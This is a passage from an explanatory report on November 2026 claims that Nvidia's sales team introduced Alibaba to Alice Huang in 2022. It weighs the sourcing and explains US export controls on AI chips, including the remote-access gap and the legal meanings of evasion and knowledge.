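# The November 2026 report that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang

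## Nvidia's chips, the companies involved, and how computing power is rented abroad

The Information reported in *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* (November 2026) that the sales team of the American chip company Nvidia twice introduced the Chinese technology group Alibaba to a businesswoman named Alice Huang in 2022, months before US limits on selling advanced chips to China took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs* that the aim was to give Alibaba a way to use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The story mattered because US officials suspect Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. It also mattered because Megaspeed, a Singapore company she later controlled, went on to rent Nvidia chips to Alibaba and is now under US investigation over alleged smuggling,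 though it denies wrongdoing.

### Chips, servers and racks

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can also be split into many simple calculations done at the same time. A server is a computer in a data centre that typically holds eight of these chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers are held in a cabinet called a rack, and in Nvidia's newest designs the whole rack works as one machine.

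AsiaOne's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026) describes a leasing deal that Reuters found in a Chinese central-bank registry. The deal covered 128 servers with eight chips each, or 1,024 chips in total, at a declared value of up to $450,000 a server. The chips had a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or slightly less than one petaflop (a million billion arithmetic operations a second) per chip.

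Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2023 at somewhat more than 10²⁵ operations. One of those chips, running continuously at its full rated speed, would need about 328 years to do 10²⁵ operations, and all 1,024 would need 117 days. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of the rated speed, the 1,024 chips would take nearly ten months and 10,000 chips would take about a month. The servers alone for 10,000 chips would cost around $560 million at the declared price.

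The chips also have to work together, exchanging results after every small step of training, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle. They therefore need fast networking hardware, and Reuters found more than 10,000 Nvidia network cards of one type and 730 of another listed at the same Shanghai data centre.

Five kinds of Nvidia chip come up repeatedly in the story.

| Chip | What it is | Sale to China |
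|---|---|---|
| A100 | The 2020 generation, and the standard training chip at the time of the introductions | Needs a licence since 2022 |
| H100 | Its successor, roughly three times as fast | Needs a licence since 2022 |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China | Free until the US tightened its limits in 2023 |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Limited sales under special conditions |
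| GB200 and GB300 | The Blackwell generation, which pairs GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processors | Has always needed a licence |

The sought-after Blackwell products were until recently Nvidia's most powerful for data centres, and the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic train their leading models on them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A GB300 NVL72 rack holds 36 Grace processors and 72 Blackwell chips, the same number of Blackwell chips as nine ordinary servers. It is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg.

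### The companies and Alice Huang

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, co-founded the company in the United States 33 years ago. He told Congress that it began with graphics chips for more realistic video games and that early design failures nearly put it out of business, according to ChinaTechNews's summary of his remarks, *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026). *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews, puts the company's market value on 6 November 2026 at about $4.5 trillion.

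Nvidia designs its chips, and much of what it sells reaches data centres inside servers that other companies build. One of these companies, Aivres Systems of California, supplied Megaspeed (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). Two or three companies can easily come between Nvidia and the people who run programs on its chips.

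Alibaba is best known for online shopping. It also owns China's largest cloud business, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, and develops the Qwen language models. It therefore needs chips for both its cloud customers and its own research. Nvidia has promoted the third generation of Qwen to programmers on its developer site. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed largely through a subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Apex).

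Alice Huang, also reported under her Chinese name Huang Le, is not related to Jensen Huang. She worked in finance before moving into data centres. According to the Associated Press's *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026), she worked for the Chinese investment bank CITIC Securities and HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong, then held senior posts at an investment firm, Shanghai Hexi, from around 2015 to 2017. Reuters identifies Hexi's founder, Kang Wei, as her husband.

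Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that researches global security, says Alice Huang's control of Megaspeed began that month. Megaspeed became a cloud company that buys Nvidia hardware, installs it in data centres outside China and rents out the computing power. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) counted seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts.

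It is unclear when Huang left Megaspeed. By November 2023 her shares had passed to a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong, and the company no longer listed her as a director, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In May 2026, Culper Research, a firm that profits when share prices fall, quoted a Megaspeed employee who called her "actually still our boss".

Shanghai Century Litong does similar business inside China, renting powerful servers to customers who need a lot of computing. Nvidia named it a preferred cloud partner. Reuters found corporate records that connect the company to Kang Wei and to Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu. Lettall Electronic, a Chinese manufacturer, invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024.

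### Which company Alice Huang ran in 2022

Neither Megaspeed nor Century Litong fits. Alice Huang took control of Megaspeed only in March 2023, and in 2022 it was close to an empty shell. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) puts its assets that year at US$75, a figure from press reports on Singaporean company records. Tatlow also writes that Huang helped found Megaspeed, which makes sense for the 2023 relaunch but not for the 2015 company. Century Litong did not exist until 2023.

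The evidence is thinner for her interests in mainland China. The fullest account is *黄乐，和她在国内的千亿算力局*, by the Chinese finance commentator 李丹Fintalk (2026), who writes that an investment firm linked to her partnered with the games company Century Huatong to set up a data-centre developer, Shanghai Century Longteng, in the second half of 2021. In June 2022 the city government of Wuhu signed a deal for a Longteng computing park at a planned cost of about 32.6 billion yuan. Reuters supports part of this account. It found a 2022 government announcement that named Kang Wei as Century Longteng's executive director, and it reported that an investment company linked to him and Huang Yu used to hold shares.

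The commentator also looks at a second firm, an investment consultancy that Alice Huang founded and passed to her sister in 2017. Unnamed insiders told the commentator that Alice Huang had stayed in charge of it.

The most likely candidate is Century Longteng, with Alice Huang as a backer and her husband as the named executive. This is a guess based on one commentator's account and her husband's job title, which are too little to support firm conclusions.

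Accounts of her experience also appear to conflict. Stanciuc reports that two of The Information's three sources described her as new to renting out computing power in 2022, whereas the Chinese commentator says she was in the data-centre business from 2020. Both could be right, because developing a site involves arranging land, electricity and local government finance, and someone can do that for years without leasing out a GPU.

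### Export controls and the three routes to a chip

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, oversees the controls on advanced AI chips. Chips that exceed its technical limits need a licence for China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which the press calls the blacklist, of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, has been on it since 2023. Tatlow explains that the controls are meant to keep the best American chips out of Chinese hands while the two countries compete over AI.

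These rules cover goods, so they apply most easily when a physical object changes owner or crosses a border, but a Chinese company does not always need either to happen. It can buy the hardware openly (direct purchase), obtain hardware that someone declared for a different user or country (diversion), or leave the hardware abroad and use it over a network (remote access).

Suppose a GB300 NVL72 rack is on its way to a data centre in Malaysia, and an AI company in Beijing wants the rack's 72 chips.

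In a direct purchase, the Beijing company orders the rack itself or through a subsidiary, and may use it in Malaysia or move it to China. Either way, a Chinese company owns the chips, and US rules bar Chinese companies from owning certain advanced chips, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). The seller would need a licence, and President Donald Trump has said he does not want Blackwell chips going to China for now. The US government has been more willing to allow sales of weaker chips. It approved shipments of the H20, another chip Nvidia made for China, in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, and later allowed limited H200 sales in return for a 25 per cent fee.

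In diversion, a Malaysian company buys the rack and declares its own data centre as the destination. A truck then takes the rack away, and after a stop or two it is running in Shanghai. On paper, the rack is still in Malaysia and has a Malaysian owner, but the Beijing company has paid for it and uses it in China. This is smuggling, the simplest kind of diversion. A rack can also be diverted without being moved, if the Malaysian company hands it over to a user it did not declare.

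The price gap explains why people take the risk. The Chinese commentator 茉莉聊聊天 (2026), in *爆买48亿美元，黄乐到底怎么做到的？*, cites Reuters figures from April 2026 showing that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, also of the Blackwell generation, cost about $550,000 in the United States and nearly double that in China. The Business Times has reported loan documents that give the serial number of one of the big racks in a Shanghai data centre, although Jensen Huang had earlier claimed that these racks were too large to smuggle.

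With remote access, the Malaysian company owns the rack throughout, and the rack stays where it is. The Beijing company signs a contract for computing capacity, often with a large deposit. Its engineers log in from China, upload their data and code, run the training and download the finished model. The same commentator points out that the goods never pass through customs and the money goes through a bank, much as for any cloud service.

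The rack's owner carries most of the upfront cost. It has to order the equipment, find a building with enough power and cooling, and borrow against the rent it expects to collect. Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 for this kind of business, covering equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans.

For the Beijing company, renting is nearly as good as owning while the contract lasts, because it gets the same chips and ends up with the same model. But the owner, or a government able to pressure the owner, could suddenly cut off its access.

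Remote access is also much harder to detect from outside. An inspector who finds the rack in Malaysia with the right serial number can tell that it hasn't been smuggled, but not who is logged in. Reuters also could not tell from the Megaspeed documents who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese firms had used it remotely, and it found no evidence in them that hardware had reached China.

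The US government requires a licence for direct purchases of restricted chips and prosecutes diversion, but until November 2026 it left remote access largely outside its export controls.

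## 2022: the introductions, as reported in November 2026

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu wrote the story for The Information on the word of three people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reporters normally keep that phrase for people who took part in something or saw the records of it. The three are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they worked for Nvidia, Alibaba, a lender or Alice Huang herself, or what they stood to gain by talking in the middle of a scandal. They also did not all vouch for the same things. Going by Stanciuc's account of the article, support for the claims breaks down like this:

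| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang twice in 2022, months before the export controls | Three |
| The introductions helped her win Alibaba as a customer | Two |
| With Alibaba on board, she got bank loans to pay for Nvidia chips | Two |
| Nvidia introduced Alibaba to other companies for the same purpose | One |
| The purpose was to give Alibaba a way to use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | No separate count |

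The report's most modest claim, that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba twice in 2022, is the one with three sources. An introduction can be a dinner, an email with both sides copied in or a formal meeting. Stanciuc attributes both introductions to the sales team as a whole and does not name an employee. Two introductions make a chance encounter unlikely. The first may have led nowhere, or Nvidia's staff may have introduced her to two different parts of Alibaba.

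Washington told Nvidia in late August 2022 that it would need a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China, and it published wider rules that October. "Months before" therefore suggests the first half of the year or early summer, when Alibaba could still buy A100s and have them delivered in China. It is unclear why Alibaba would have wanted to rent them in Southeast Asia at that point. Alibaba or Nvidia may have expected restrictions, or Alibaba, which already ran cloud data centres in the region, may simply have wanted more capacity there. The word "workaround" in The Information's headline suggests the first explanation. Choosing between the two depends on what people at the companies expected in early 2022, and none of the claims with a stated number of sources is about that.

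Two people close to events went further, saying that the introductions won Alibaba's business for Megaspeed. Other reporting supports the claim that Alibaba became a customer. Bloomberg reported a week earlier that Megaspeed had rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and people familiar with Megaspeed told the Financial Times that Alibaba was its largest client, according to China Money Network. That the introductions won the business is the two sources' judgement. Alibaba was looking for computing power and Alice Huang was looking for tenants, so they might have found each other anyway.

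The last claim, that the sales team introduced Alibaba to several companies with the same aim, would matter most if it were true. The two introductions between Alibaba and Huang could have been a one-off, but introductions to several companies would suggest a practice that some manager probably approved. Only one person made this claim, and The Information could not learn who the other companies were, so nobody else can check it until someone names one of them.

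### Why a newcomer with one large customer can borrow

A bank would normally hesitate to lend tens of millions of dollars to someone as new to the business as Alice Huang for equipment that loses value every year. A contract with Alibaba makes the bank more willing to lend.

Suppose a newcomer wants 100 servers at $200,000 each, about the price of Nvidia's own eight-chip A100 machine at its launch in 2020. The other figures here are invented but plausible. She has $4 million of the $20 million she needs and asks a bank to lend her the rest over three years at 8 per cent interest. She would repay about $6.2 million a year and spend another $2 million a year on electricity, space and staff.

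Most banks would turn her down if she had no customer signed up. They would have to guess how many servers she could rent out. If she rented out half of them and took in $5 million a year, she would have $3 million left after running costs, less than half of what she owed. The bank could seize the servers, but by then Nvidia would be selling something faster, and the servers would fetch far less than $200,000 each.

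Now suppose Alibaba signs a three-year contract for all 100 servers at $10 million a year. After running costs she has $8 million a year, which is 1.3 times the repayments. The bank no longer needs to assess her business skills closely, because it is in effect lending on the credit of Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China. It can protect itself further by having the rent paid into an account it controls and taking the servers as collateral.

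She orders the hardware only after that. The bank releases the loan, the supplier delivers, a data centre installs the machines and Alibaba starts paying. If nothing goes wrong, she keeps about $1.8 million a year, and after three years she owns 100 servers free of debt, for which she put up a fifth of the price.

Everyone in the chain gains something. Alibaba gets the use of $20 million of equipment without buying it. Nvidia gets an order that would not exist if the bank had refused, and it earns as much from a chip sold to a newcomer as from one sold to Alibaba. A sales target is reason enough for a salesperson to put the two in touch. This doesn't rule out a second motive, but the introductions alone are poor evidence of one.

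The weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on a single customer. If Alibaba left, or a government barred it from renting, the income would stop while the debt remained. Lenders therefore prefer the contract to last at least as long as the loan, and a deposit from the customer is even better. Megaspeed's later contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex included large deposits, one of $2.12 billion, according to Newtalk's *路透：Megaspeed涉133億美元輝達AI硬體合約* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the company records that Reuters obtained.

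The lender also has to believe that the chips will arrive, which was far from certain once demand took off in 2023. Nvidia could help with this too. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2023, days after a change of ownership, and Stanciuc writes that this status gave it preferred access to chips.

In early 2025, Alice Huang and Kang Wei looked for backers for a data-centre project in Southeast Asia worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to two investors they approached who spoke to the Financial Times. The pair told investors that getting Nvidia chips would not be a problem, and a person familiar with the talks said they named Alibaba as a client. A bank would have wanted the same two assurances in the earlier case, a supply of chips and a big customer.

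In January 2025, a subsidiary of a Shanghai company that Alice Huang had founded and her sister then owned pledged server hardware valued at 485 million yuan as collateral for financing. The Hong Kong Economic Journal, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting on the documents in November 2026, noted that it was unclear from the documents whether Alice Huang took part.

This makes the two sources' story believable, but it doesn't prove that she got bank loans in 2022 or soon after. Stanciuc's account gives no bank, amount or date for the loans.

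The missing date matters because Megaspeed was nearly an empty shell in 2022, and Alice Huang did not control it until March 2023. If Megaspeed was the borrower, the introductions came before the export controls, but the loans and chip purchases came after them. If one of her mainland interests borrowed the money in 2022, the purchases could have come before the controls, but it is harder to see how the loans paid for chips in Southeast Asia. The first sequence fits the company records better. It would also mean that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang when she had a plan but was still months from controlling the company that would carry it out.

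### What the three sources did not claim

Alibaba was to have remote access to chips in Southeast Asia, and none of the claims in the table involves a chip entering China. The Information's summary can obscure this because it describes Alice Huang as "the alleged Chinese spy involved in smuggling Nvidia chips into China" in the same sentence as the sales team's introductions. The smuggling allegation comes from other reporting about other transactions, most of which took place years later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

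Stanciuc also distinguishes renting from smuggling. She writes that US export controls did not cover the Southeast Asian route in 2022, which affects whether it is fair to call the route "evasion".

The spying allegation became public only in November 2026. Stanciuc sets out no claim that anyone at Nvidia suspected spying in 2022, and a salesperson then would have seen Alice Huang as a former banker who had invested in data centres.

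The Information's founder, Jessica Lessin, promoted the story as showing "how it was done". If the sources are right, the story does show how a newcomer could get started in this business with Nvidia's help. But her phrase is an overstatement if it refers to how restricted chips got into China, which the story doesn't cover.

### Jensen Huang and the sales team

No known source says Jensen Huang arranged the introductions or knew about them at the time. If any of the three people had said he was involved, The Information would very likely have put it in the headline, because he was the biggest name in the scandal and had resigned as chief executive earlier that month over his reported relationship with Alice Huang.

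The dates that reporters have established don't connect him to the introductions either. An earlier article, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, traced the relationship back to "at least 2023", a year or so after the introductions, and linked it to at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments. *黃樂涉75億美元NVIDIA晶片交易 上海世紀利通扮關鍵角色* (2026), a summary of that article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, repeats the date and reports that Alice Huang's network of companies in China, Singapore and Malaysia was active from then on.

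But "at least 2023" is only the earliest point the reporters could confirm, and the acquaintance may be older. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, The Information has also reported that Kang Wei got to know Jensen Huang in the 2010s. That is a possible route from her circle to the top of Nvidia well before 2022, though nobody has reported that anyone used it for this purpose.

Less attention has gone to how Nvidia's sales team knew Alice Huang, or knew of her, before it introduced her to Alibaba. The contact may have come through Kang Wei's acquaintance with Jensen Huang. Alice Huang may also have been an obvious prospect. In June 2022 Century Longteng, the developer linked to her and Kang Wei, signed its deal for the computing park in Wuhu, and anyone selling AI chips in China would have wanted to meet the people behind it. The second explanation seems more likely, but it is a guess.

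The Information's *Jensen Huang's Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers* is about Jay Puri, Nvidia's former head of sales. For years, major customers could turn to him when they wanted chips or attention. Alice Huang was one of them, so she had access to him at some point, but that does not show that he made or approved the 2022 introductions. She was not yet a major customer then, and a sales organisation of Nvidia's size makes many introductions that its head never hears about.

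### How the story changed in the retelling

The Russian technology site 3DNews published its version on November 18 and got the chronology wrong in its opening. It placed the contact between Alibaba and Alice Huang several years before the 2022 controls, while The Information had written that it was months before. Further down, the 3DNews article gives the correct year, 2022, for both introductions.

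The mistake matters because several years before the controls would mean about 2019, when Alice Huang had no known data-centre business and Alibaba had little reason to expect a ban on buying AI chips. Contact at that time would have been either innocent or part of an elaborate scheme planned with remarkable foresight. A gap of a few months allows a more ordinary explanation, that people in the industry could sense the controls were coming.

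3DNews said in its headline that Nvidia helped Alibaba get round US sanctions. This partly reflects The Information's headline, since a workaround for export controls already sounds similar, but 3DNews changed the meaning in two ways. First, a workaround can be legal, as when a company moves work to a country where the rule does not apply, whereas helping someone get round sanctions sounds like taking part in an offence. Second, "sanctions" usually means measures against a particular person or company, but in 2022 the US was restricting goods, and Alibaba was not on the Entity List. The Russian press often uses "sanctions" for any US trade restriction, so 3DNews probably used the word out of habit, but it suggests to readers that Alibaba was a banned customer.

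Other outlets sharpened the story in similar ways. The Taiwanese news site SETN (三立新聞網) ran two versions on the same day. One of them, *美媒爆輝達2022年當「中間人」！ 牽線阿里巴巴搭上黃樂繞過晶片禁令*, calls Nvidia a "middleman" that connected Alibaba with Alice Huang to get around the chip ban. Its summary contradicts that headline by correctly putting the introductions before the controls, when there was no ban to get around. The summary then adds an accusation by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Nvidia knowingly sold to China. The three sources did not make that accusation, but it looks like confirmation when placed beside their claims.

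Four hours later SETN published its second article, under a headline that said Nvidia helped Alibaba evade controls. The summary below it attributes the story to anonymous sources and keeps "months before". That day's headlines overstated what the sources had claimed, but the text below them kept most of the qualifications.

DIGITIMES makes a different error in its headline, *傳NVIDIA業務團隊牽線 阿里巴巴2022年成為Megaspeed客戶* (2026), which has Alibaba becoming a Megaspeed customer in 2022. No company of that name existed until March 2023. Stanciuc similarly writes that Megaspeed was not the only company Nvidia introduced to Alibaba, as if Megaspeed had been the one introduced in 2022. Both seem to be using the name as shorthand for Alice Huang's business, which is understandable but somewhat misleading, because it dates the start of the commercial relationship to before the controls. The evidence places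 only the introductions that early.

The German investor site finanzen.net did better in *Wirbel um NVIDIA und Alibaba* (2026). The headline uses the verb form that German newspapers reserve for claims they pass on without endorsing, attributes the introduction to Nvidia's sales team rather than its leadership, and calls Alice Huang an alleged spy. Stanciuc's is the most useful of the English versions because she separates what three people said from what two said and states that her outlet, The Next Web, has not independently verified the report.

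### The companies' answers, and later evidence

Nvidia, Alibaba and Alice Huang do not appear to have publicly responded to the claim about the introductions. There are statements about related matters, some of which are easy to mistake for responses.

The week before The Information's story, Bloomberg asked Alibaba about its relationship with Megaspeed, and Alibaba declined to comment. In late November, after Washington put Apex on the Entity List, Alibaba objected that Apex had never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions, Newtalk reported. That could be true without contradicting Osawa and Liu's sources, who had described introductions and rented computing power.

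The same is true of Nvidia's statement that its "policy is to comply", which Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 2 in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*. Nvidia was responding to the story about Megaspeed's contract records, which came two weeks after the story about the introductions. If the controls did not cover the Southeast Asian route in 2022, Nvidia could have made both introductions and complied with every rule then in force.

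Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing only in general terms. Megaspeed, Alibaba and BIS did not respond to Reuters about the contract records. Beijing has denied the spying allegation.

Nvidia's silence is weak evidence of whether the introductions happened. Companies under investigation tend to say as little as possible, on their lawyers' advice, and Nvidia may need weeks to establish what a sales team did four years ago. Still, if it had checked and found that the introductions never happened, it would have had good reason to say so.

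Later reporting has neither confirmed nor corrected the story. The articles of November 18 all rely on Osawa and Liu's report and add no new sources. The contract approvals reported by Reuters cover 2024 and 2025, and the loans from Alibaba to Megaspeed that the Financial Times found in company documents date from 2024. The documents that have come out since make it close to certain that Alibaba and Megaspeed did business on a large scale, but they start too late to show who brought the two sides together in 2022.

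Records from 2022 could settle whether Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang. Examples include emails between Nvidia's sales staff and Alibaba, or a bank's file on the first loan, which should name the customer whose rent would repay it. Nvidia's independent directors can look for the emails. They have opened an investigation into whether Jensen Huang was the target of a foreign intelligence operation, and the question of when Nvidia's staff first dealt with Alice Huang falls well within it.

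## Whether the arrangement evaded US export rules

If the arrangement was what The Information's three sources described, it almost certainly broke no US law. When Nvidia's sales team made the introductions, Alibaba could still buy A100s and run them in China, so nobody needed permission to help it rent some in Southeast Asia. Over the next four years BIS tightened the rules on who could buy Nvidia's best chips and where the chips could go, but it did little to restrict who could use them remotely. It did become illegal to send the chips to China without a licence, or to sell them to someone knowing they would go there illegally. Accusations of either offence concern later deals and need different evidence.

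### The rules from August 2022 to October 2026

The first restriction came in a letter on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to an Nvidia filing quoted by Shacknews in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explained in *Trade Matters* (2022) that the Bureau of Industry and Security rarely uses such letters, which let it require a licence because of the risk of military use. The terms Nvidia disclosed were about exports to particular countries and did not mention renting chips elsewhere.

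BIS followed that October with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to export the chips to China, re-export them there from another country or transfer them within China. BIS said it would refuse most applications. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so US law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and located in Malaysia. The licence requirement depended on where the hardware was going, so a chip bound for a Singapore data centre didn't need a licence, regardless of who later used it remotely.

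For about a year, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore could have bought H100s and installed them there, so Alibaba did not need someone else to own the chips.

BIS ended that with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. From then on, a company needed a licence to buy the chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said it wanted to keep such firms from getting chips "through their foreign subsidiaries and branches". The rule therefore covered purchases by Apex, even though Apex is a Singapore company. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, but not to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia.

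BIS knew by October 2023 at the latest that its rules left a gap for remote access. In its 2023 rule, it asked the public what regulations might be warranted for customers who develop large, potentially dangerous AI models on rented computing power, and how a provider could recognise such a customer. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) listed cloud access among the topics that BIS had not fully addressed.

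The outgoing Biden administration came closest to closing this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. The rule could have brought Megaspeed's own purchases under US control. But exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

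On the same day, May 13, 2025, BIS issued its first detailed warning about renting, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A company might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train AI models for a Chinese customer, and an American might need one to provide services supporting the training. This applied only if the company or person knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a model for online shopping or a general chatbot would normally not be covered. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

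Direct sales became easier in the meantime. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips, including the H200, with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS had no general rule on remote access to chips outside China until ten months later.

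The last change before November 2026 was a clarification on May 31, when BIS (2026) said that the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied. Companies had asked because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, stressed in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) that the requirement covers Chinese-owned companies outside China. But BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

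In October 2026, a Chinese technology company that was not on the Entity List therefore had these options:

| What the company wanted to do | US position |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Licence needed, with case-by-case review |
| Buy Blackwell chips for use in China | Licence needed, and President Trump opposed such sales |
| Buy either for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed since November 2023 |
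| Rent either abroad from a non-Chinese owner | Generally no licence, unless someone involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use |

### Attempts in Congress to close the gap

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the House in April 2025, would extend export controls to the use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate banking committee. The last action listed in CongressDocket's tracker, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, is dated January 13.

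Four senators from both parties had introduced their own version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, "does not explicitly address remote access", according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). BIS may have asked questions in 2023 instead of writing a rule partly because it doubted its own authority.

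A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026). Its sponsors were mainly concerned about cloud providers in the United States, so it would have done little about a Singapore company renting out servers in Malaysia.

One of those sponsors, John Moolenaar, chairs the House committee on China. Tatlow reported that in mid-November he was still calling for export-control legislation in the year-end defence bill. This suggests that neither bill had become law. BIS acted before Congress did, issuing an interim rule that McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described as closing the loophole.

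### What the law means by evasion and knowledge

Export law makes a distinction similar to the one tax lawyers make between avoidance and evasion. Someone who moves to a state without income tax has avoided the tax, while someone who only pretends to have moved has evaded it.

Section 764.2(h) of the export regulations bans any transaction or other action taken with intent to evade the regulations or the 2018 act. The government must show that intent, but it does not have to show that an illegal shipment went through.

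Paragraph (e) bars anyone from selling, financing, transporting or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation involving it has happened, is about to happen or is intended. General Prohibition 10, elsewhere in the regulations, is much the same. In its May 2025 statement, BIS added that exporters may not "self-blind", meaning they can't avoid the rule by taking care not to find out.

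"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the export rules than in everyday speech. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, summarised it as actual knowledge or reason to know. It also includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, which the government can infer from evidence that someone ignored the facts or avoided learning them. Suppose a Malaysian customer orders 1,000 servers for a building with enough electricity for 100. A seller who ships them without asking where the other 900 will go may have "knowledge" even if nobody mentioned China. Hughes Hubbard told chip companies to expect cases of this kind in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*.

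BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving that the company knew it needed a licence. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

### Four acts, from an introduction to a shipment

Introducing Alibaba to Alice Huang in early 2022 required no licence. Alibaba was not on the Entity List, and selling it A100s was not banned. The Russian site 3DNews's use of the word "sanctions" is most misleading here, because under many US Treasury sanctions programmes an American who merely facilitates someone else's deal can break the law, so an introduction might be enough. Export controls also ban facilitating, but that ban covers support for weapons programmes and certain military and intelligence uses. When companies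 asked about the term in 2023, BIS replied that other agencies' interpretations do not apply to its rules.

Charging someone over the introductions would require evidence of a conspiracy. A prosecutor would have to show that the person joined a plan to send chips to China illegally and that the plan continued after the licence requirement began on August 26, 2022. None of The Information's sources is known to have described such a plan. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so the deadline for charges based only on events in the first half of 2022 would fall in the first half of 2027.

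It is less clear whether the rules allowed the sale of chips to a Southeast Asian company that rents them to Alibaba. Until November 2023, neither the buyer's ownership nor its customers' nationality normally affected whether a sale needed a licence. After that, a sale needed one if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Megaspeed's registered office is in Singapore, and by November 2023 its shares had passed from Alice Huang to a Singaporean. Having a Singaporean owner makes it easier to show that the company has no Chinese parent, but nobody has shown that this was the reason for the transfer.

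A prosecutor could argue that Megaspeed was really run from China and that Nvidia knew it. The argument would require evidence of where Megaspeed's managers made decisions, and in 2023 BIS was itself asking for comments on how to define a company's headquarters.

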